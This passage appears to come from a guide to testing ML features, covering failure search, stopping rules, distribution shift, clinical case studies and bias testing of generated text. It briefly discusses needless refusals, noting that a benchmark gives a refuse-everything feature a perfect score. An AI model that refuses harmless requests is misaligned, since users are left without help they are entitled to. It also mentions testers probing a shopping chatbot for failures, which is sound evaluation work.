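Here *v* is 1 if the question is clear and answerable from the photo, and *w* is 1 if the target's answer is wrong. Each is 0 otherwise. The term *d*₁ is higher when the question differs in meaning from earlier ones that the target got wrong on the same photo, and *d*₂ is higher when it opens with less common words. The constants *s* and *c* set the size of the reward and the penalty.

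The researchers used 1,000 everyday photos and a small target model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The target model wrongly answered 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions, compared with 39.9% of those from the best method without this kind of training. The trained questioner's questions covered 126 skills, compared with at most 109 for the other methods. The exact failure rates are uncertain because human raters agreed with the automatic judge on only 75% of the answers they checked.

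### More failures or more important ones

When Jain and colleagues removed both diversity terms from the reward, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the number of skills fell to 108. The questioner had learned to repeat a few kinds of question that usually caused failures. A team that judged its search by the failure rate alone would have preferred this narrower version.

A varied set of failures may still be unimportant. One question from the full version asked which traffic light was immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, and a blind person is unlikely to ask that. But the same research also found that a larger target model failed 43% of questions about detecting labels, and those failures matter a great deal to a blind person holding a medicine packet.

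*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple measure of a cluster's importance, which is its error rate multiplied by its share of all errors. An image classifier in the paper got 31% of all purses wrong, but 42% of those with no visible buckle. Purses with no visible buckle accounted for 64% of the errors on purses, so they score 0.42 × 0.64 ≈ 0.27. For the photo feature, dim photos score 0.24 × 0.40 ≈ 0.10 and foil packs score 0.40 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05. The measure ignores severity, so it ranks dim photos above misread medicines. It also assumes that the test set has the same mix of inputs as real use, which is not true of questions that a program wrote to cause failures.

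None of the four language-model methods came with a measurement of how often users would encounter the failures or how much harm they would do. *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that automated searches find failures worth fixing. A large model questioned a small one designed for phones, starting from a human-written list of weaknesses, and found failures in categories that the list did not cover, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic. Training on the diagnosed failures improved the small model more than training on the same amount of general data in all four areas of ability measured. The large model gave most of the new failures its maximum severity score, but that score does not measure harm to users.

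### People as finders

People find unlisted failures because they use a product for their own purposes. Informal testing is the cheapest way to benefit from this, and it is how an Apple data scientist discovered that hands confused an image classifier. But a few testers will mostly encounter common failures. Misread foil packs make up 0.8% of the photo feature's test photos, so someone who takes 50 typical photos has about a 33% chance of getting at least one. Ten such testers have about a 98% chance between them, but a blind tester may not notice the mistake.

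Paid testers can supply many more reports. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, trained a model that detected glasses in photos of faces with over 99% accuracy. They paid online workers to explain in a sentence why it had failed on particular photos. Software arranged similar sentences together, and ten AI practitioners used them to form and test hypotheses. The model improved when it was retrained on more data of the kinds they identified. Sentences worked better than short tags, which could not capture actions or complicated features. In an earlier project, Beat the Machine, people quickly found web pages that a hate speech detector misclassified, but the researchers did not look for patterns in the errors.

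Cabrera and colleagues note that such reports are useful only when people can understand the input and see the output. For the photo feature, blind testers could take the photos and say what they wanted to know, and sighted testers could check the descriptions.

In user-led audits, people outside the company decide what to test. In 2021, for example, Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study of WeAudit, a tool for auditing image generators, in which users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Practitioners considered the reports specific enough to act on. Such audits are valuable because the auditors are free to choose what to test, but their coverage therefore depends on who takes part and what they care about.

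Park and colleagues also studied how to divide the work between people and AI. They asked 71 students, most of them new to this kind of testing, to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested messages to send, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half used the tools first. On average, 4.0% of attempts produced a failure without the tools and 14.2% with them. Students also tried more strategies with the tools, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. But the average number of failure types each student found rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which was not significant after correction, and the students as a group had covered every type without the tools.

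Some of the higher success rate may come from how the students judged the replies. They decided for themselves what counted as a success, and they could see the AI's verdict when using the tools. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. Six students said the suggestions had influenced or narrowed their own ideas. It would be sensible for testers to try their own ideas first, ask for suggestions when they run out, and record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

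### When to stop

A search could go on forever, so the team should choose a stopping rule before it starts. One useful quantity is the Good–Turing estimate. The team takes a random sample of errors from realistic use, sorts them into kinds, and calculates:

share of errors that belong to unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of errors examined

If many kinds of error have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet. Suppose the photo feature's 600 errors include 12 kinds that appear only once (an invented figure). About 2% of future errors would then be of kinds the team hasn't seen, and such errors would affect roughly one photo in 830.

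A team can reasonably stop searching when this share falls below a limit set in advance, such as 2%, and a last round with a different method finds no new failure that could injure someone. After an automated search, the last round could be user testing. The estimate does not work for questions from ProbeLLM or a trained questioner, because those are not a random sample of real use. It also depends on how finely people sort the errors, so the team should set the sorting rules beforehand.

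A search that finds no failures limits how common they can be. If a failure affects a share *p* of photos, the chance that *n* independent photos all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the feature names the medicine correctly on 300 randomly chosen packets, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But if users photograph 50,000 packets a month (an invented figure), there could still be up to 500 wrong names a month. The result also doesn't apply to packets unlike those in the sample. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, also acknowledge that the dataset limits what such a search can find.

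A search that finds no failures tells the team little if the method is too weak to find them. The team can test the method on a failure it already knows about, dim photos, which account for 40% of all errors. It removes the lighting labels and checks whether the search still identifies dim photos as a problem. If the search misses them, the team has no reason to trust it when it finds no other failures.

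## Predicting performance when conditions change

A test set gives error rates for one mix of photos. Before release, a team also wants to know how the feature will perform in homes darker than those in the test set, with a camera that isn't yet on sale, or in a country where it has no users. The team can estimate this in four main ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Method | What it assumes | Sign that the assumption is false |
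|---|---|---|
| Reweight existing results to the expected mix of conditions | The error rate within each condition stays the same | A small labelled sample from the new conditions gives different rates |
| Run a stress test, such as darkening photos | The test resembles the real change | Real dim photos produce different errors from darkened ones |
| Run a trial at a new site | Other places of use resemble that site | Results vary widely from site to site |
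| Estimate accuracy from unlabelled data | The model's confidence falls when its accuracy falls | People label a sample and find many confident mistakes |

### Reweighting existing results

Reweighting is the cheapest method because it needs no new labels. The team keeps the error rate it measured for each condition and changes only how much each condition counts:

predicted error = sum over conditions of (expected share × measured error rate)

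Dim photos made up 10% of the photo feature's test set. Suppose the team expects 30% of users' photos to be dim (invented, like all the feature's figures below). With the same model and the same error rates of 4% on other photos and 24% on dim ones, the predicted overall error rate is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 24% = 10.0%, up from 6.0% on the test set.

When there are too many conditions to list, the team can weight each labelled photo by how common its kind is in expected use, divided by how common it is in the test set. If dim photos make up 30% of expected use but 10% of the test set, each dim photo gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each bright one gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If users take a kind of photo that the test set lacks, weighting can't make up for it.

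The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It examines cases where the population changes and the data get worse at the same time. For example, the feature might gain users with darker homes in the same month that a software update starts compressing photos more heavily. Reweighting by brightness would account for the darker homes but not the compression.

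### Splitting a drop in performance into parts

Suppose the team runs a small trial in which 30% of the photos are dim, and measures an error rate of 13%. The lighting mix explains four of the seven added percentage points. If the trial had only 300 photos, the 95% interval would run from 9.7% to 17.3%, which includes the predicted 10.0%, so the other three points could be due to chance. With 1,000 independent photos, the interval would run from 11.1% to 15.2%, which excludes the prediction, and the team should look for another cause.

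*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a general method for splitting such a drop. Some inputs may appear in only one of the two datasets, so there is nothing to compare them with. The method therefore defines a shared mix, in which an input is common only if it is common in both datasets. If an input has frequency *p* in the test set and *q* in the trial, its share of the shared mix is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). For the photo feature, this gives 84% bright photos and 16% dim ones.

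Suppose the trial's error rates were 7% for bright photos and 27% for dim ones. The team can then move from the test result to the trial result in three steps.

| Lighting mix (invented figures) | Error rates from | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 10% dim | Test set | 6.0% | |
| Shared, 16% dim | Test set | 7.2% | +1.2 |
| Shared, 16% dim | Trial | 10.2% | +3.0 |
| Trial, 30% dim | Trial | 13.0% | +2.8 |

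The first and last changes come from the mix of inputs and together make up the four points that reweighting predicted. The first is large when the new data contain more of the hard cases already in the old data. The last is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the old data. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between these two can be arbitrary. The middle change is the difference in error rates when the mix is held fixed, so the mix can't explain it.

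The meaning of the middle change depends on which properties the team compared. If they had compared everything in the photo, the three points would mean that similar photos now had different right answers. But they compared only lighting, so the points could also come from other differences among bright photos or among dim ones, such as more handwriting or a worse camera. The team would have to read some of the errors to find the cause.

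When inputs have many properties, nobody can count frequencies directly, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which dataset an input came from. The inputs it can't classify reliably are the ones common to both datasets, and its probabilities provide the weights. The method needs labels from the new conditions, but often far fewer than training a new model would.

Different parts of a drop in performance call for different remedies, as the researchers show with models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. One model, trained in West Virginia, was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. When the researchers split this drop into parts, they attributed much of it to a change in how the inputs relate to employment. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added it and trained again on West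 Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

Another training set had too many people aged 25 or under. The split attributed the loss in accuracy to the mix of inputs. Because the data included some older people, the researchers only had to give them more weight, which raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the split attributed the loss to unfamiliar inputs, and adding new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the earlier example, collecting more of the same kind of data in West Virginia would still have left out education.

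These demonstrations somewhat favour the method because the researchers built the shifts themselves and knew the right remedy. Photos are harder to handle than census tables. A related method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces performance drops to more specific causes, but it can handle images and text only as summaries, such as short lists of numbers or named concepts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method that searches for the subgroups with the largest drops.

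### Equal scores, different behaviour

A team can run stress tests before it has any data from the new conditions, but the results may apply only to the exact model it tested. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

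Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not *β* and *D* separately. A *β* of 0.3 per day with infections lasting ten days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a *β* of 0.7 with infections lasting two days. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

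The same thing happens with image models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and other random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

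Pretraining on far more data did not solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model 30 times. The copies averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test and again differed by only about 0.1 points, but on images with very low contrast they differed by 1.9 points.

The random seed can also affect social harm. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured the correlation between each version's choices and the actual share of women in each occupation. The model should have ignored that share because the sentence itself gave the answer. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

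A team that has tested the photo feature in dim light should therefore test it again after every retraining, even if the overall score hasn't changed. The team could also train several copies of the model and release the one that does best on the stress tests. It would need to check that copy on new photos, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

### Accuracy on the line

There is evidence that a model's ordinary test score predicts its performance on other data quite well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, after a standard rescaling of the percentages. In many cases, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For one widely used set of small photos and a later set built to imitate it, the line explained 99.7%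 of the variation among 1,060 models. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, by an amount that could be predicted from accuracy on the familiar data.

If the photo team had several earlier versions of the model and labelled photos from the new conditions, it could fit such a line to the earlier versions' results and use it to estimate the next version's accuracy.

Accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue images. Models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. A line relating the two accuracies, fitted to models that range from poor to excellent, is also little help in predicting which of two nearly equal models will do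 better, and that is usually the choice a product team has to make.

More recent work argues that popular datasets make the linear relation between accuracy on old and new data look more general than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) say in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a dataset can test for harmful spurious correlations only if those correlations change between training and testing. They show that in a dataset that tests for them properly, accuracy on old and new data should not have a strong positive relation. Most leading benchmarks do show one, so they are poor tests of this kind of failure. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data.

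The line can also hide failures inside a single dataset. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a 2025 conference paper, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. In chest X-rays, according to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs. Because the search looked for reversals, it was likely to find some by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for all of them, given the size of the groups and what their members had in common. A team should fit separate lines for important slices, such as medicine packets, before trusting a single line for the whole dataset.

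### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once a product or trial is running, unlabelled inputs are plentiful, and several methods try to estimate accuracy from them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed one of the simplest, called average thresholded confidence:

1. Take labelled photos from the old conditions and record the model's confidence in each answer.
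2. Choose a threshold so that the share of photos below it equals the error rate. For the photo feature, 6% should fall below it.
3. Apply the same threshold to unlabelled photos from the new conditions. If 11% fall below it, the estimated error rate is 11%.

The method only matches the totals, so the photos below the threshold need not be the ones the model got wrong. In tests on many image and text datasets, its estimates were usually within about six percentage points of the true accuracy and often much closer. They were worse when a category contained kinds of things that were missing from training, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. In tests of this kind, the best version of the method was off by about 7 to 18 points on average, and earlier methods were off by more.

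Foil packs, which have a 40% error rate, show how the estimate can be wrong. If foil packs rose from 2% to 12% of photos and the error rate for each kind of photo stayed the same, the overall error rate would rise from 6.0% to about 9.5%. But if the model were just as confident about foil packs as about other photos, the estimate would stay at 6%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model or the kind of shift, no method can always estimate accuracy correctly from unlabelled data. The same photos could have different sets of correct labels, and the model's accuracy depends on which set is true. Even if a team knew that either the mix of inputs or the mix of labels had changed, but not which, a method that was right in one case could be wrong in the other.

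*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. A method succeeded if the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' actual performance was above 0.7. Nine methods succeeded on a set of small photos with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, but none did on wildlife photos from cameras in new places. One method, average thresholded confidence, had a correlation of 0.95 on the damaged photos, 0.67 on one of the wildlife sets and 0.05 on chest X-rays of ill women, a group the researchers chose because models do badly on it.

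Some of the worst results came from spurious correlations. In one set of celebrity photos, most of the blond people were women, so models learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently classified blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues divided another dataset into groups without strong spurious correlations, the prediction methods worked. Their poor results on spurious correlations are a problem for robustness analysis, because these are among the failures teams most want to be warned about. Methods that do well on darkened or blurred photos may also fail when real conditions change.

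Performance under changed conditions is still hard to predict for large pretrained models. In Yu and colleagues' tests, three of the four best methods worked better on models that had learned from image-text pairs or without labels than on models pretrained with ordinary labels. Most methods got worse with a larger type of model, but average thresholded confidence did not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images. On clean images, accuracy improved if the model declined to answer when it was least confident. As cloud, blur and similar damage increased, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of answers disappeared, and for the most overconfident models, doing so lowered accuracy. The photo feature's rule of declining to read a packet below a set confidence could fail in the same way on the worst photos.

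Other recent work tries to make the estimates more reliable:

- Models are often overconfident when some answers are much rarer than others, as with packets that contain nuts. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct confidence separately for each answer and then combine several corrected scores.
- Comparing two models can mislead, because they may agree more when both are wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a large general-purpose model as a second reference and generally gets better estimates than earlier methods. This should help least with inputs that both models misread.
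- *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on pretrained models for tables of data, separates a measure of how much the inputs have changed from a measure of whether the change does harm. It proves that falling confidence tracks falling accuracy, but only under certain assumptions. One is that, on unfamiliar data, the model's confidence in its fallback answer matches how often that answer is right.

Research on a different question, whether a language model suits a task at all, has produced a more hopeful result. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covered 316 tabular tasks and found that the spread of a model's predictions on unlabelled data was a strong signal of how well it would perform.

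A label-free estimate is most useful for deciding where to spend money on labels. If the estimated error rate jumps in one country, the team should label photos from there first. If it stays flat, the team should still label a small random sample, because mistakes the model makes with high confidence would not raise the estimate.

### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

A trial at a new site avoids most of these assumptions because people check the model's answers. A well-known example involves a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records systems. The model warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before an independent team published a large test. Cai and colleagues cite that test as a case of a model performing "substantially worse" in use than its vendor had said.

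*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 past stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures.

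At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 843 of them, or about one in eight, compared with about one in 15 if stays had been flagged at random. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. These results may differ from Epic's figures partly because the researchers used clinical criteria to define sepsis, while Epic had relied partly on billing codes.

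One hospital might be unusual, so later tests matter. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one US network and found scores on the same measure from 0.55 to 0.73. Testing the model only at the best hospital would have overestimated its performance at the other eight. Fairness improvements can also fail to carry over to new hospitals. MIT describes a study in which researchers reduced the gaps between patient groups in medical imaging models, but the gaps reappeared at other hospitals.

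The sepsis model's measured performance also depended on when its predictions were made. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it again at Michigan. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It did little better than guessing before doctors had ordered a blood culture, which is a sign that they already suspected infection. The model seems to have learned partly from what doctors did, so its predictions often added little to what they already knew. As with the roadside detector, an ordinary held-out test would not reveal this. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

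### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A model can also work well at a new site while the product built around it has problems. Google developed a model that checks photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and it had performed as well as specialists on stored images. In some Thai clinics, nurses took the photos and sent them to a specialist, and results could take ten weeks. The new system was meant to give results within minutes.

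Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, visited 11 of these clinics between November 2018 and August 2019 to observe and interview nurses. For safety, the system rejected photos too poor to judge reliably. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, and busy nurses had little time to retake photos. Patients whose photos the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work, even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads and cut the number of patients a clinic could screen in a day.

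Stress tests would have caught only some of this. D'Amour and colleagues, many of them also at Google, trained ten copies of a similar retinal model and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Such a test can reveal a weakness in the model, but it can't show whether a nurse is able to turn off the lights before taking the photo.

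The model itself later did well in the field. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same photos, and their false alarm rates were about the same.

A trial of the photo feature should therefore count photos left without a description, repeated attempts and waiting time as well as wrong descriptions. If the feature gave no description for 21% of photos and a wrong one for 6% of the rest, users would lack a correct description for about 26% of their photos (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.06).

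## Testing generative features for social harm

Suppose the photo feature mentions skin colour when it describes Black strangers but not when it describes white ones. Every description could be accurate, so raters who check only for errors would pass them all. But together the descriptions would imply that white people are the norm and everyone else is an exception.

Generated text and images are hard to test for such harms. There is no single right answer to compare a description with. Users can photograph anything or type any request into a text box, so a test set covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The same output can be helpful in one context and harmful in another. A blind user choosing make-up, for example, may want to hear about skin colour. Showing people of many ethnicities suits a request for a picture of doctors, but Google's Gemini drew heavy criticism in 2024 for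 showing German soldiers of the Second World War the same way.

The team therefore needs a written policy in place of an answer key. It can then test in six steps:

1. Write down what counts as unacceptable output for this feature.
2. Collect prompts or photos for each type of harm and each locale, meaning a language as people use it in one region.
3. Generate several outputs for each prompt.
4. Have people and models grade the outputs against the policy.
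5. Measure how well the graders agree.
6. Report the rate of violations for each harm and locale, with an interval.

### Writing the policy

A rule such as "no offensive descriptions" leaves each grader to decide what is offensive. The photo feature's policy could be more specific.

| Rule (invented) | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Do not guess people's jobs from their sex | "A woman in a white coat" | "A nurse" |
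| Do not guess at illness, poverty or crime | "A man asleep on a bench" | "A drunk on a bench" |
| Treat skin colour the same way for every group | Mention it only when the user asks | Mention it only for some groups |

A grader can check the first two rules one description at a time. Checking the third requires comparing descriptions, so the team has to plan a separate test for it.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the models behind its AI features, describes a safety taxonomy of sensitive subjects that Apple uses as its starting point. The taxonomy has six categories and 58 subcategories, including slurs, controversial topics and stereotypes. Apple tests the models on tasks such as summarising and brainstorming with sensitive content. It then tests each feature separately, on data designed around the risks to that feature's users.

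Software can turn a written policy into tests. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) did this for ten areas of safety and found that many of the most advanced models frequently violated the policies. Violation rates depend on how strict the policy is, so a team can compare its rates with another company's only if both used the same policy.

The policy should also cover needless refusals. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a public safety test in four languages, scores a model 1 for refusing a harmful request, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for complying. A feature that refused everything would get a perfect score. This scoring makes sense when every prompt is an attack, but such a feature would be useless to a blind user who wants to know whether a bruise has spread. The photo team should add harmless photos that resemble risky ones and count how often the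 feature refuses to describe them.

### Prompts for each harm and locale

The number of prompts grows quickly. A team that wrote 50 prompts for each of 58 subcategories in ten locales would have 29,000 prompts. With five outputs per prompt, it would have 145,000 outputs to grade.

To extend its test sets to new languages, Apple uses machine translation and synthetic data, which native speakers then refine. Translation carries over only the harms that the original test set covers, and an English prompt set is unlikely to contain a slur known only in one part of Indonesia. Apple also consults legal, language and cultural experts and does red teaming in each locale, where people try to provoke harmful output from its features. According to a posting for Apple's Global Safety team, the same group is responsible for policy, red teaming and evaluation in international markets, which makes it easier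 to turn a local discovery into a rule and a test.

Prompts also go out of date. When *AIR-BENCH Live* replaced a set of prompts from 2024, the average score of 14 models fell by 0.06, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell by 0.20. Scores also varied widely by subject. Nearly all the models scored above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity, but many scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00, but only because their providers' moderation systems blocked every attack before it reached the model. The result is useful to buyers of the whole service, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to a harmful request that got past the filters. A team should test its feature both with and without the filters to learn what users will experience and how much the feature's safety depends on filtering.

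### Sampling and grading

Generative models usually involve some randomness, so the same photo can get a harmless description on one run and a harmful one on the next. If a photo gets a harmful description one time in ten, generating ten descriptions has a 65% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 10% for a single description.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team generates five descriptions for each of 1,000 photos of strangers, and careful human grading finds 60 violations, a rate of 1.2%. If all 5,000 descriptions were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.9% to 1.5%. But descriptions of the same photo tend to pass or fail together, as do photos by the same person. If the correlation between descriptions of the same photo is 0.3, the 5,000 descriptions give only as much information as about 2,270 independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.8% to 1.7%. The team should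 also report how many photos led to a violation, because 12 photos that failed every time and 60 photos that each failed once would both produce 60 violations, but probably for different reasons.

Because violations are rare, two graders can agree on almost everything and still disagree about what a violation is. Suppose each of two people flags 20 of the same 1,000 descriptions, but only five descriptions are on both lists. They agree on 970, or 97%. If each had flagged 2% at random, they would have agreed on about 96.1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

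kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The graders' agreement score here is only 0.23 out of 1. The team should find out which rule the graders read differently, rewrite it with examples and have them grade again. Some disagreement will remain, because people from the group described may recognise an insult that others miss. The team should look at those cases separately, because a majority vote would discard those people's judgement.

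A model can grade all 145,000 outputs cheaply, but even a small error rate matters when violations are rare. Suppose a grading model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable descriptions. Of the 5,000 descriptions, it would flag 48 of the 60 violations and about 49 acceptable ones. The measured rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.2%, and half the flags would be false. If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total:

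true rate = (flagged rate − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

To estimate those error rates, people have to grade random samples of both the outputs the model flagged and those it passed. They should do this in every language, since a grader that works well in English may not work as well in Thai.

Apple grades with both people and models, but neither its 2025 report nor its June 2026 introduction to its third generation of models gives violation rates, so outsiders can judge its procedure but not its results. In the 2026 introduction, Apple reports that human graders preferred the new version of its small on-device model on 45.6% of prompts and the old version on 23.3%, but on responsible AI it says only that the latest models "show significant progress".

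### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, an iPhone alert carrying the BBC's logo falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple's AI had written the alert by condensing news notifications. According to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025), other false alerts under the BBC's logo named the winner of a darts final before the match and said that a well-known tennis player had come out as gay.

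The BBC complained that month. Apple responded in January by promising to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, but this promise drew more criticism. Apple then turned the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps, as the BBC reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics.

An error that would be trivial in a summary of a shopping alert can be serious in one about a death. Apple recognises this kind of risk in its technical report, published six months later, where it says it looks at how gaps in quality can make harm worse when the content is sensitive. Summarising notifications is also harder than it looks because, as heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points out, a notification is already very short and the model has nothing else to work from. A suitable policy would forbid any claim that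 the original notification doesn't support, and the test set would include many real headlines about deaths, crimes and sports results.

News summaries returned to all users with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users could now turn summaries on or off for three categories of app. Only the news category carried a warning in red, which AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes as "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". Apple said little about what else had changed. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps and could not recall any since the feature's return. That is one person's memory, but a drop from one a week to none over several months is unlikely to be luck.

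The BBC could catch the false alerts because it knew what its own headlines had said. No one can check a summary of a private message in the same way, because the sender never sees the summary and the recipient may read it instead of the message. Outsiders who want to know how such summaries treat different groups have to write their own test messages and examine the summaries they get back.

### Changing only the name

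A counterfactual test changes only one detail of an input, such as a name or a group term. If the outputs differ systematically, that detail must be the cause. Because outputs also vary at random, the team should run each version several times and check whether outputs for different names differ more than repeated outputs for the same name.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used this method to study whether ChatGPT treated users differently because of their names. The researchers had models answer the same requests for users whose names suggested different genders or ethnicities. A second language model compared the answers so staff did not have to read private conversations. The overall quality of the answers did not depend on the name. When a name changed the answer, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended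 tasks, such as writing stories, and in older models. The second model's judgments matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on ethnicity, so the results for ethnicity are less certain. The study mainly covered requests in English, and its models are long out of date.

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), a more recent test by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found large differences in how often Apple's summaries mentioned a character's ethnicity. AI Forensics wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity, and had Apple's on-device model summarise every version ten times, for 8,000 summaries in all. The summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53% of white characters, 64% of Black ones, 86% of Hispanic ones and 89% of Asian ones, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated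 stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Even if all ten summaries of each version had been identical, leaving only 200 independent results per group, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the 11 points between white and Black characters (*p* ≈ 0.025). This is the same failure as the photo feature's unequal mentions of skin colour, and a grader who read the summaries one at a time would probably miss it.

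AI Forensics also had the model summarise 200 real BBC headlines. The model kept women's first names in 80% of cases and men's in 69%. This is weaker evidence because the headlines about women and men also differed in other ways. For example, some of the men may have been footballers whom readers know by surname.

Another test used more than 70,000 short texts that each mentioned two people with different jobs, followed by a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity, but 77% of the model's summaries assigned the pronoun to one person. Of those assignments, 67% followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon, compared with about half if the model had guessed at random.

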